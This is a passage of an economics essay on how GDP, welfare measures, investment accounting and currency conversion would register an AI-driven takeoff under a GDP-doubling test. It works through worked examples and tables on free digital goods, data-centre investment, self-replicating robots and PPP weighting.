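where *p* and *q* are the prices and quantities of ordinary goods, *z* is the quantity of the free good and *w* is what users would want for giving up a unit of it. GDP-B growth is the growth of *T*, deflated by the ordinary GDP deflator. If households would want $300 a year to give up the tax chatbot, GDP-B is unchanged when the advisers are idle and rises 1% when they find other work, which matches the bottom row of the table.

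People might exaggerate in a survey, so the Facebook experiments held some participants to their answers. Researchers offered participants different sums to leave the site for a month, then paid a random few of those who agreed and checked that they stayed away. The share who accepted at each price traces out a demand curve. In 2017, a sample of 1,388 Americans gave a median value of $37.76 for a month of Facebook, with an uncertainty range of about $27 to $52.

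A later study, run in partnership with Facebook's owner, Meta, covered 40,000 people in 13 countries. Participants were offered between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook. One in fifty had a chance of being held to the answer, and about 400 people deactivated their accounts for a total of about $20,000. The median value placed on Facebook was $31 a month, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. To value nine other digital services, the researchers asked people to pick the most and least valuable items from short lists, then used the Facebook results to convert these rankings into dollars. The estimated value of all ten services was $2.5 trillion.

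The newest survey, of about 33,000 Americans in December 2024 and March 2025, covered a much wider range of things, including 264 conventional items from eggs to health insurance. Brynjolfsson describes its results as very preliminary. The 24 categories of digital goods were worth about $900 a month on top of what people paid for them, or 18% of average income. Access to ChatGPT had a median value of $25 a month, about the same as eating bananas. That is $300 a year, the same as the adviser's fee, but it covers everything people do with ChatGPT.

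Any one service has a modest effect on growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the benefits of Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American welfare growth, and counting those of better smartphones about 0.63 points. The smartphone estimate is large, but it rests on how much money participants in a Dutch university laboratory would accept to give up their phone cameras.

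These valuations depend on what else is available, which is a problem for a series meant to run over time. Suppose tax advice is worth $500 to a household. While advisers still charge $300, the household would want no more than $300 to give up a chatbot that offers the same advice, because it could hire an adviser instead. Once all the advisers have left the profession, it would want $500. GDP-B then rises by $200, though the household is no better off than when the chatbot arrived.

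Adding up the valuations of many goods raises a similar problem. Someone who gives up her smartphone also loses maps and messaging, so valuing all three separately counts some benefits more than once. The $900 total allows for substitution within categories, such as between two map apps, but not across them. Coyle makes a related objection in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle on Two Think Minimum* (2025), that GDP-B needs to account for people's limited time. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors partly answer this, because the price a person names for giving up Facebook already takes into account the time and data it uses. But people have to divide the same waking hours among all these services, so the sum can still be too high.

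Some use of free digital services may also be worth less than the payment people demand to give it up. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that lack of self-control causes 31% of social media use.

### The limit that income sets

If AI gave people more free goods while their paid consumption stayed the same, GDP-B would double only if those goods came to be worth about $6,800 a month, up from $900. Average income in the survey is about $5,000 a month ($900 divided by 18%), so income and free digital goods together come to about $5,900, and double that is $11,800.

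Nobody can pay $6,800 a month out of an income of $5,000. If researchers measured the benefits by willingness to pay, income plus benefits could never exceed twice income, and would approach that limit only if people were willing to give up all their income, even their food money, for free services. Since free goods already add 18%, the total could grow by a factor of at most about 1.7. A version of GDP-B based on willingness to pay therefore can't double even once more unless ordinary real income rises.

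Willingness to accept, which the experiments measure, isn't limited by income as willingness to pay is. A person might refuse to give up electricity for any sum. The two measures agree for small changes, as Trammell notes, but they can differ greatly for the loss of something important, and AI may become that important. In the 13-country study, 27% of people valued Facebook at more than $100 a month, the highest offer. How much more they would want doesn't affect the median, but it does affect the total, which a few people who refuse any price could make arbitrarily large. GDP-B could therefore double several times, but the result would depend mostly on the answers that are hardest to check.

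A doubling test also needs measurements over time, and most of these surveys cover only one point in time. The project plans to publish GDP-B annually and later every quarter. To fill in past years, Brynjolfsson's group has had the language model GPT-4 Turbo answer as people of various ages and incomes would have. Its median valuations of Facebook didn't differ significantly from those in eight waves of human surveys between 2016 and 2024. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the group had published the first two waves years earlier and the model may have learned from them.

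Even a perfect survey would leave path dependence untouched, as Trammell points out.

### Work that moves into the home

A household that does its taxes with a chatbot has taken over work that the market used to do. Hulten and Nakamura (2022), in *Is GDP Becoming Obsolete?*, analyze such changes through a "consumption technology" that people use to turn purchases into the things they want, as a cook turns groceries into dinner. If this technology improves, people get more from the same purchases but GDP doesn't change. Expanded GDP adds the money value of the improvement. Trammell describes expanded GDP as GDP with home production included, but home production is only one application of the idea.

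Hulten and Nakamura value the improvement at either the most a person would pay to have it or the least she would accept to go without it, so the limit set by income applies to expanded GDP as well as to GDP-B. They give no new estimates. They also insist that any addition to spending be matched by an addition to income, so that the accounts balance. If the chatbot's advice adds $300 to consumption, someone must have earned $300 by producing it. Paul Schreyer of the OECD suggests, in a comment quoted by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, that the household is the producer, using its own time and equipment. Hulten and Nakamura would keep these figures in a separate account and leave GDP as the headline number.

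Some countries already publish such accounts for housework, but AI would undermine their usual method, which values unpaid work at the wage of someone hired to do it. Suppose a household spends ten hours on its own tax return and the going wage is $30 an hour. The account values this work at $300. With a chatbot, the return takes one hour, so the account shows $30, a fall of 90%, even though the household gets the same return and nine extra hours of free time. Coyle and Poquiz attribute this to the assumption that human labour produces nearly all household output, an assumption that will fail as AI and robots do more of the work. Brookings proposes treating AI devices at home as household capital and measuring the services they provide. That would work for a robot that a family owns, but less well for a chatbot that runs on a company's servers.

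Coyle and Poquiz would also measure time directly. They cite the economist Ha-Joon Chang's claim that the washing machine changed the world more than the internet because it changed how people, especially women, spent their days. Saved hours are easy to understand and need no price, but they can't double very often. If someone is awake for 16 hours a day and has 5 of them free, her free time could rise at most 3.2-fold, even if machines did all her paid and unpaid work.

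Coyle and Poquiz warn that measured output could fall across the economy while welfare rises, because AI removes transactions that used to count toward it, such as doctor visits that a chatbot makes unnecessary. Their argument is most convincing for households and for public services that statisticians value at cost. If a tax office replaces a $10 million helpline with a $1 million chatbot that works as well, its measured output may drop by $9 million.

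The argument is much less convincing for businesses. Suppose a bakery, rather than a household, used to hire the $300 adviser. When the bakery switches to the free chatbot, its costs fall by $300, so its value added rises by $300 while the adviser's falls by $300. GDP doesn't change at first, but it rises by whatever the adviser produces once she finds other work. Statisticians don't have to put a value on the chatbot to measure this gain.

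Carol Corrado, an economist who specialises in measuring intangible investment, makes the general version of this argument in her *Review of “Making AI Count”* (Corrado 2025). Coyle and Poquiz complain that total factor productivity doesn't show how AI makes firms more efficient. Corrado replies that it will still capture the cost reductions, as it did with earlier technologies. She and her co-authors estimate that the production and use of software and software research account for about half of American labour productivity growth outside farming from 2017 to 2024. She takes this as a sign that AI has already had a very large effect, though the category includes a great deal of software unrelated to AI.

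She agrees with much of the rest of their paper, including the case for measuring time, and with the complaint that official statistics change too slowly. She also sees an opportunity in AI features bundled into older software, because hedonic price indexes need products that differ in their features. She thinks the 2025 accounting standard's separate category for AI software is nearly useless, since AI is now part of ordinary software.

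### Lifetime utility from wages, risk and interest rates

Trammell and Jones start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), so they avoid having to list goods, whether free or paid. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* explains that if workers need an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, the VSL is $10 million.

A person who dies loses the utility of the rest of her life, *W*. Dividing this by *U*′, the utility she gets from one more dollar, turns it into money:

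VSL = *W* / *U*′, so *W* = VSL × *U*′.

Economists can't observe *U*′, but interest rates show how fast it changes. A dollar saved for a year becomes 1 + *i* dollars. Someone who is content with how much she saves must value this as highly as spending the dollar now. If she also discounts future enjoyment at a rate ρ, the utility of an extra dollar must be changing at roughly ρ − *i* a year. With an interest rate of 5% and ρ of 1%, it falls about 4% a year. Growth in lifetime utility is therefore

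*g*(*W*) = *g*(VSL) + ρ − *i*.

All three terms can be in current dollars, so the formula needs no deflator and never asks which good replaced which. Trammell and Jones set ρ at 1% and add one point to the interest rate on American treasury bills, because investors accept a low return on bills for their convenience. Their estimates, in percent a year, are:

| Period | Growth in VSL | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime utility |
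| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |

On these figures, life in the United States has become about a fifth less worth living since 1980, a period that includes the arrival of the internet, smartphones and most of the free services that GDP-B is meant to count. The apparent decline more likely comes from the data. The VSL estimates for 1940 to 1980 come from one study of young men's wages, while the 2024 figure of $13.7 million comes from the Department of Transportation. Trammell worried in an earlier post, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, that joining the two might not teach us much, since different methods give very different values.

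An error of one percentage point in any of the three terms changes estimated growth by one point, which compounds to a factor of 2.3 over 84 years. People may also pay more for safety for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are. Trammell mentions loss of belief in heaven and greater awareness of dangers at work.

Income constrains this measure much less than it constrains willingness to pay for free goods. A VSL of $13.7 million means paying $1,370 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, and a person with an ordinary income could pay twice that. At a ρ of 1%, if the VSL grows about 16 percentage points a year faster than the interest rate, lifetime utility doubles in four years. If the gap is about 68 points, it doubles in one year. The widest gap in the table is 9 points, in the 1940s, which would double lifetime utility in about seven years.

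But the VSL reflects everything people expect from the rest of their lives, so the measure might rise well before output does. Suppose someone with 40 years to live learns that, starting ten years from now, AI will make every year twice as good. Ignoring impatience, the rest of her life becomes equivalent to 70 years at today's quality instead of 40, so her lifetime utility rises 75% on the day she hears the news. If she instead comes to believe that AI will probably kill her, her lifetime utility falls, even while output is doubling.

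## Investment in chips, data centres and robots

Five American technology companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) spent $381 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the companies' plans for 2026 at $755 billion and estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, much of it for AI. Households don't buy data centres, so the welfare measures in the last section would count this spending only once it led to something people use. Gross product counts it as soon as the equipment is bought. World output could therefore double mainly because firms were building machines, and people disagree about whether such a doubling should count.

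### Which machine activity is output

National accountants apply the rule for wheat and bread to machines. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, work through the main cases for the American accounts:

| Activity | Treatment | Direct effect on GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company builds and equips a data centre | Investment | Adds the price, less imported parts |
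| A person pays for a ChatGPT subscription | Consumption | Adds the price |
| The Department of Defense runs models on a commercial cloud | Government consumption | Adds the price |
| A foreign firm uses a data centre in the United States | Export | Adds the price |
| A laboratory trains a new model on a rented cloud | Investment in research and development | Adds the price |
| A car maker runs its production line with AI | Intermediate use | None |

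The car maker's spending raises GDP only if it leads to more or better cars. The export in the table adds to American GDP, but it adds nothing to world GDP if the foreign firm uses the computing to make something else.

Training runs are a less obvious case of investment. A run uses up its electricity and chip time within weeks, but accountants treat it as investment because the resulting model can be used for longer. Carpinelli and colleagues note that this applies only if the company records the purchase as research. If the company records it as a running cost, the purchase is not counted in GDP.

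The 2025 revision of the *System of National Accounts* classifies AI as a sub-item of computer software. Purchased systems are recorded at market price and those a company makes for itself at cost, as Strassner explains in *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. The revision treats data in the same way. When a respondent to the consultation complained that the draft did not mention AI services, the editors proposed adding a few words to the passage on cloud computing, according to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*.

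Reclassifying spending as investment has changed measured growth only slightly so far. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has experimented with treating the data that American firms gather for their own use as investment. This would have raised growth by 0.07 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2024, according to *Toward Economics Statistics On*.

Valuing AI at cost may matter much more. If two laboratories each spend $2 billion on training, and one model earns $50 billion while the other fails, each run adds $2 billion to investment. If AI researchers later make the same advance for $200 million, recorded investment falls by 90%, unless statisticians have a price index that accounts for the lower cost. Coyle and Poquiz see a similar problem with films, designs and software that AI can generate for almost nothing, because their cost is a poor guide to their value.

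So the choice of valuation could determine the result of the doubling test in a takeoff driven by AI research. In a comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano suggests that a natural method would value human thinking equally in every field. He calls this fair but "not maximally charitable" to his original claim. He would prefer the net present values that "alien accountants looking at earth" would calculate, and on that definition he thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely. No statistical agency values research this way, but the accountants would presumably put a high value on AI research years before it earned much, so output would start rising earlier.

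### AI investment in American growth

Estimates of how much AI investment added to American growth in 2025 differ widely. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment over the whole year at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* (2026).

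Much of the disagreement is about imports. Suppose an American company pays $100 for a server and $80 of that goes to foreign producers. Investment rises by $100, but American firms and workers produced only $20 of it, so statisticians subtract the $80 when they calculate GDP. The subtraction removes foreign production that was counted in investment, and does not mean that buying the server reduced American output.

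Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025 before this subtraction and about 0.3 points after it. Over the first nine months, the net contribution averaged about 20% of growth. For later quarters, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Axios reports these results in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) makes a similar calculation for the bank ING over a full year.

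| Period | Estimate | Before imports | After imports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | over 1 point | 0.3 points |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

The 0.73 points in early 2026 were about a third of that quarter's 2.1% growth, in line with Knightley's judgement that AI accounts for roughly a third of American growth. In the third quarter of 2026, the net contribution was again close to zero. AI-related investment added about as much to growth as AI-related imports subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). The net figure depends heavily on when equipment arrives. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's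 *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimate that such imports took 1.5 points off third-quarter growth, and say companies were stocking up before a tariff took effect in December.

All these estimates rest on rough categories because the accounts have no line for AI. "Computers" includes ordinary office machines, and "software" includes much that is unrelated to AI. New price data can also change the estimates. The Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%. Software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new figures for software prices (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026).

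Investment figures also leave out the services that data centres sell. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. At full use it would pay for itself in well under a year. They conclude that new data centres could soon add as much to GDP through their services as through their construction. This assumes that most of the services go to final users, which seems doubtful. Knightley cites bank records suggesting that only 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI tools, and the services that firms buy to run their businesses count as intermediate inputs. Research, exports and government would have to supply the rest of the final demand.

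The argument over imports mostly doesn't apply to world output. A server that the United States imports from Mexico is part of Mexican output, and the chips inside it are part of Taiwan's. Imports and exports cancel out across all countries, so the whole $100 counts. US growth figures that subtract imports therefore understate how much the building boom adds to GWP.

### Robots that build robots

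Today's chips and data centres still need people to design, build and install them. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI lets capital "self-replicate", which typically speeds up growth. The simplest of these models can be written in a few lines.

Suppose there are *K* robots, and each can build *A* robots a year or make other goods that take the same effort. Total output is then *AK*. The owners devote a share *s* of output to new robots, and a share *d* of the existing robots wears out each year. Next year's stock is

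*K* + *sAK* − *dK*,

so the number of robots grows at the rate *sA* − *d*. If *A* stays constant, output grows at the same rate. In an ordinary economy, extra machines become less useful as they start to outnumber the workers who run them. Here the machines are also the workers, so growth can continue at the same rate without any new invention. If *A* rises as well, growth accelerates.

In the model, the saving rate is 30%, a fifth of robots wear out each year, and new robots start work the year after they are built. This gives the following requirements.

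| Growth in output | Robots each robot must build per year | Time to build one robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% a year | 0.77 | 16 months |
| 18.9% a year (four-year doubling) | 1.30 | 9 months |
| 100% a year (one-year doubling) | 4.00 | 3 months |

Going from ordinary growth to annual doubling would require robots to copy themselves about five times as fast. The whole supply chain would have to speed up, because a robot that assembles another in a day from bought parts still relies on mines and chip plants that also have to be reproduced.

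Trammell uses the octopus as a benchmark for how fast robots could copy themselves, since an octopus can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. He thinks machines could go much faster, because nothing suggests that evolution optimised this rate and because robots could specialise along a long supply chain, whereas each octopus egg has to build a whole octopus alone. If all the robots' output were reinvested, multiplying 250,000-fold a year would mean doubling about every 20 days. Real octopus populations grow far more slowly because most of the young die. Trammell accepts that this benchmark holds only while there are enough natural resources. Robots would also need energy, and physical measures would have to be used to estimate how much.

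He also argues, without relying on copying, that if robots did everything people do, but 100 times faster, the next thousand years of discoveries and new products could arrive in ten. He sees two gaps in this argument. Some research steps must happen one after another, and robots might change the economy's direction as well as speed it up.

For a fully automated world, Trammell takes growth at about the octopus rate times the saving rate as a natural central case. That is six or seven orders of magnitude (powers of ten) above today's growth. But he is very unsure. The middle half of his distribution for peak growth runs from one order of magnitude above today's rate to twelve. He puts a quarter of his probability below that range, partly because regulation might hold growth back for decades and partly because spending might shift to new goods that improve slowly. Together with his one-in-three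 chance that something in fixed supply limits GDP first, this gives

⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ = ½

as the chance that growth never exceeds about ten times its present rate.

Since that is around 30% a year, Trammell's numbers imply at least an even chance that world output never settles into doubling every year, even though most people would call such growth a transformation. These are one economist's rough odds, and he says he is better at generating insights than at weighing them.

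Growth might also accelerate well before robots can do everything. In the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of the tasks in the economy, and 30% a year once it can do roughly 50% to 70%. Even with extra obstacles, including a ban on displaced workers moving to other tasks, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. The model's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, which partly explains why they find much smaller gains.

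The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of its output. Potlogea and Ho don't know why actual investment is so much lower, but they mention regulation, uncertainty and the possibility that their model is wrong. To invest that much, the world would have to cut other investment or consumption sharply, so people might be poorer for a time while output grew faster than ever.

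### A machine sector that triples every year

Consider a case in between today's data centres and fully self-copying robots. It uses the growth rates from the earlier model of AI and human output, so machine output triples every year while the rest of the economy grows 3%. Machines start at 1% of GWP, and their price relative to everything else stays the same. The starting point is realistic, since the $1,090 billion that Wachter and Wachter expect for 2027 is close to 1% of world output. Total output then behaves as follows:

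| Year | Machine output | Rest of the economy | Total | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 1.08 | 1.35 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.11 | 1.92 | 42% |
| 5 | 2.43 | 1.15 | 3.58 | 86% |
| 6 | 7.29 | 1.18 | 8.47 | 137% |

If output grows smoothly between these dates, the first four-year doubling ends just before year 4.1. The first one-year doubling starts about two months later, just before year 4.3, so takeoff only just counts as slow.

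Suppose that the machines only make more machines, and that people keep consuming the same share of everything else. Consumption then grows 3% a year. By year 6, total output has risen more than eightfold and consumption by 19%. If the test used consumption, there would be no doubling for 23 years, and the test would give no result.

The assumption about prices is as important as the growth rate. If machines become cheaper as they multiply, they gain weight in total output more slowly. The next table keeps the tripling and changes only the price, with weights that statisticians update continuously:

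| Price of machines relative to other goods | First four-year doubling complete | First one-year doubling starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises 10% a year | year 3.8 | year 3.9 |
| Constant | year 4.1 | year 4.3 |
| Falls 23% a year | year 5.0 | year 5.8 |
| Halves every year | year 9.1 | year 13.0 |
| Falls enough to keep machines at 1% of spending | never | never |

Falling prices delay both doublings and move them further apart, so takeoff looks slower. In the last row, output grows at a steady 4.1% a year even though the number of machines triples every year. At that rate output takes about 17 years to double, so it never doubles within four years.

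The 23% fall matches Korinek and McKelvey's figures for American computing, so that row is the closest to recent experience. But equipment prices are rising for now. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* says that the prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after decades of falling. If shortages persisted while machine output tripled, the first row would apply, and the verdict would depend on a gap of about two weeks.

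### Subtracting wear and tear

GDP includes both the machines that firms buy and what those machines then produce. When machines have short lives, GDP can be much higher than the amount available to consume. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts one year and earns $33,000 from customers who use it for pleasure. If a firm replaces the chip every year, GDP is $63,000 a year, but $30,000 of that only replaces the old chip. Net domestic product, which is GDP minus depreciation, is $33,000.

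AI hardware wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff point out in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026) that each generation of equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the last, but that firms have to keep investing to benefit. Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres to add much less to net income than to gross income over a long period, because their owners must replace the equipment often.

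Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses 25% of its value each year and that the stock was worth $620 billion before the boom. Applying this rate to their spending figures gives the five companies' net investment. The last two rows give the results if spending stays at its 2027 level.

| Year | Spending ($bn) | Depreciation ($bn) | Net investment ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 226 | 155 | 71 |
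| 2025 | 381 | 173 | 208 |
| 2026 | 755 | 225 | 530 |
| 2027 | 1,090 | 357 | 733 |
| 2028 | 1,090 | 541 | 549 |
| 2030 | 1,090 | 781 | 309 |

Gross spending stays the same after 2027, but a growing share of it replaces old equipment. If this continued, net investment would approach zero while the companies still spent more than a trillion dollars a year.

During a very fast expansion, depreciation matters much less because most of the machines are new. If machine output triples every year and 25% of the stock wears out, depreciation equals only about 11% of machine output. Using net product for the machines in this example delays both doublings by about six weeks and does not change whether the takeoff counts as slow or fast. Net product is therefore useful for checking whether a boom is still adding capacity, but it does little to distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one.

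The 2025 accounting standard subtracts the depletion of natural resources as well as depreciation, whereas the 2008 version subtracted only depreciation, according to the IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026). This could become important if robots used up ores and fuel on a large scale.

### Consumption or capacity

Many economists would say that production exists for the sake of consumption, and that a boom which never reaches consumers is a waste. On this view, machines that only build machines shouldn't count as growth. But leaving out all investment would be a mistake, because people invest in order to consume more later. Martin Weitzman showed in 1976 that, under certain conditions, net product already takes this into account:

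*C* + *pI* = *r* × (present value of all future consumption),

where *C* is current consumption, *I* is net investment, *p* is the price of a unit of investment and *r* is the interest rate.

For example, suppose net product is $100 and the interest rate is 5%. If people consume all $100 every year for ever, that consumption is worth $100/0.05 = $2,000 today. If they instead consume 80% of net product each year and invest 20%, next year's net product is $101, and consumption starts at $80 and grows 1% a year. That consumption is worth $80/(0.05 − 0.01), which is also $2,000. A dollar of net investment is worth the same as a dollar of consumption because it buys future consumption of equal value.

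The equation supports counting the machines only if their output eventually leads to consumption. If everybody knew it never would, investors who cared only about consumption would pay nothing for the machines, and *p* would be zero. So the constant relative price in the tripling example implies that buyers expect the machines to make consumer goods one day, or want them for some other reason. Weitzman's result also assumes a constant interest rate and no technical progress beyond what people pay for through investment. A takeoff would probably violate both assumptions, so the equation is a reason to include investment but not an exact measure of welfare.

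Consumers may get some of the benefit before the machines make anything for them. Knightley estimates that American households are spending about $144 billion a year more because AI has raised the value of their shares. The figure is rough because he assumes people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth.

The opposite view is that the doubling test should measure capacity. Trammell defines real GDP as what consumption would be if people saved nothing. By that definition, consumption in year 6 of the tripling example could be about seven times its actual level. The machines' owners could also use them for other purposes, such as making weapons or doing further research. A consumption series is close to useless for Christiano's strategic purposes, because it would show 3% growth until the owners put the machines to a new use.

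Capacity figures can also mislead. A data centre can't produce food or steel, so "seven times as much" is true only if the machines can switch tasks. Buyers may also misjudge demand. Wachter and Wachter say the $2.5 trillion that the five companies are spending between 2024 and 2027 implies either a productivity boom or the largest misallocation of capital in history. They mention the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which firms built for demand that did not arrive. GDP includes a useless data centre at the same price as a useful one, and the difference shows up only later, in depreciation.

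So far, investment is too small for a bubble to meet the test of doubling output in four years. Even in Wachter and Wachter's "singularity" scenario, where AI makes two further leaps in productivity and reaches 39% of American output, it adds 58% to GDP by about 2030. That averages 8.3% a year, less than half the rate needed to double in four years.

Capacity seems the better measure for a test about power and risk. Consumption or net product is better for measuring living standards, and there is no reason to expect one series to serve both purposes.

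### AI firms that trade only with each other

Two AI firms can't create GDP by selling services back and forth. If each sells the other $1 trillion of advice and uses it up within the year, each has $1 trillion in sales, $1 trillion in costs and no value added. Their combined revenue could double every month without changing world output.

Trade between two companies counts towards GDP as investment if what they trade lasts. Suppose a laboratory buys $100 billion of chips from a chip company, which spends $100 billion on the laboratory's AI services. The chips are investment, so they add $100 billion to GDP. If the chip company uses the services to run its offices, GDP is still $100 billion. If it records them as research into future chips, GDP is $200 billion. The two cases may be physically identical, so accountants could double the measured output of this small economy by reclassifying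 one payment.

If such firms also owned mines, power stations and factories, and sold nothing to people, their new machines would still be investment and so count towards world output under the ordinary rules. This is the tripling example taken to its limit. But to add robots to bread, statisticians need their relative price, which they couldn't observe if the two sectors didn't trade. They would have to guess what a robot would sell for if someone outside these firms wanted it, and at constant prices that guess could determine the whole result. Yudkowsky's case of an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days has the same problem in a more extreme form.

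### AI systems that own property and consume

In the national accounts, only households, governments and non-profit bodies that serve households can consume. Companies can invest or use things up in production. The electricity and computing that a company's AI system uses count as production costs, even if the system pursues its own projects. If the law let AI systems own property and statisticians treated them like households, the same electricity would count as consumption.

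Treating machines as consumers could change measured output a lot. In year 4 of the tripling example, the machines build new machines worth 0.81 and total output is 1.92. Suppose they also use computing worth 0.54 for their own purposes, which present rules do not count. If statisticians began to treat the machines as consumers in that year, measured output would jump 28% to 2.46 without any extra production. Whether the jump should also count as a gain in welfare depends on whether the machines have any welfare, which no accounting rule can decide.

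Who owns the robots could also affect real growth. People who own robots presumably want to consume much of what the robots produce, but AIs that own robots might reinvest nearly all of it. If each robot can build 1.3 robots a year and a fifth of the stock wears out annually, a 30% saving rate gives growth of 19% a year, enough to double output in four years. A 90% saving rate gives growth of 97% a year.

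## Adding up countries: market exchange rates or purchasing power parity

Each country measures output in its own currency, so calculating world output requires converting rupees, yuan and euros into dollars. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion using market exchange rates and $210 trillion using purchasing power parity, the two standard ways of converting. The two methods give fairly similar growth rates at present, but they would not if AI made one or two countries grow much faster than the rest.

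### Two ways to convert a currency

Market exchange rates are the prices at which people trade currencies. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates are the rates at which a comparable basket of goods costs the same in every country. If the basket costs $100 in the United States and 2,000 rupees in India, the PPP rate is 20 rupees to the dollar. If a dollar buys 80 rupees on the currency market, India's output is four times as large at PPP as at market rates.

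Comparisons at market exchange rates overstate the size of rich economies and understate that of poor ones because prices tend to be higher in rich countries, as the World Bank's *Global purchasing power parities data released for 2021* (2024) explains. The United States produced a little over $29 trillion in 2024, or 26% of world output at market rates. At purchasing power parity, its share in 2025 was 14.6%, behind China's 19.6%, according to the IMF.

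Anyone can look up a market exchange rate, but PPP rates require a worldwide survey of prices. The International Comparison Program, coordinated by the World Bank, runs these surveys. By the World Bank's count, the program took 56 years to publish ten global comparisons. It has been on a three-year cycle since 2016, according to the United Nations, but the pandemic moved the 2020 round to 2021. Price collection ran into 2022, according to the World Bank's *Update on the ICP 2021 and 2024 Cycles*, and results for 176 economies came out in May 2024. The World Bank extrapolated the rates for 2022 and 2023, and in August 2026 it still listed the May 2024 release as the latest. If output had been doubling every year, the world economy would have grown roughly eightfold between the 2021 reference year and the release of the results.

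The IMF weights countries' growth rates by their PPP shares of world output, while the World Bank's headline forecast uses market rates. The IMF's April tables show world growth in 2026 of 3.1% at PPP and 2.6% at market rates. At 2.6%, output takes 27 years to double instead of 23. The PPP figure has been higher every year since 2018 because fast-growing developing countries such as India count for more at PPP. An AI boom led by the United States would make the market-rate figure higher.

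### When one country grows 30% a year

Suppose the United States grows 30% a year and everyone else grows 3%. Take its share as 26% at market rates and 15% at PPP. World growth in the first year is

0.26 × 30% + 0.74 × 3% = 10.0% at market rates, and

0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 3% = 7.1% at PPP.

If world growth stayed at those rates, output would double in 7.3 years or 10.2 years. But it wouldn't stay there, because the American share rises every year:

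| Year | US share at start (market) | World growth (market) | US share at start (PPP) | World growth (PPP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26% | 10.0% | 15% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 36% | 12.7% | 22% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 47% | 15.7% | 31% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 74% | 23.0% | 59% | 18.9% |

With the drift included, world output doubles after 5.6 years at market rates and 7.0 years at PPP. The first four-year doubling ends after 8.6 years at market rates and 11.5 years at PPP. World output never doubles within a single year, because the world can't grow faster than its fastest-growing part.

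The table assumes that the price of American goods relative to other countries' goods stays constant. It might fall, because a country that produces 30% more each year may have to lower its prices to sell the extra output. If the relative price fell 10% a year, the American share of world output at market rates after five years would be 40% instead of 53%, and world growth would accelerate more slowly.

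The choice of weights can also reverse the verdict of the doubling test. Suppose American growth is 20%, 35%, 55% and 85% in four successive years and then jumps to 250%, while other countries still grow 3%:

| Year | US growth | World output (market) | World output (PPP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 35% | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 55% | 1.46 | 1.31 |
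| 4 | 85% | 2.04 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 250% | 5.09 | 3.42 |

At market rates, world output doubles over the first four years and then doubles within one year, so takeoff is slow. At PPP, output grows 65% in the first four years and 107% in the fifth, so takeoff is fast. I chose the numbers to produce this result, and with smoother growth the two measures would usually agree. But Christiano puts most of his probability for a fast takeoff close to the boundary between slow and fast, where the choice of country weights can change the classification.

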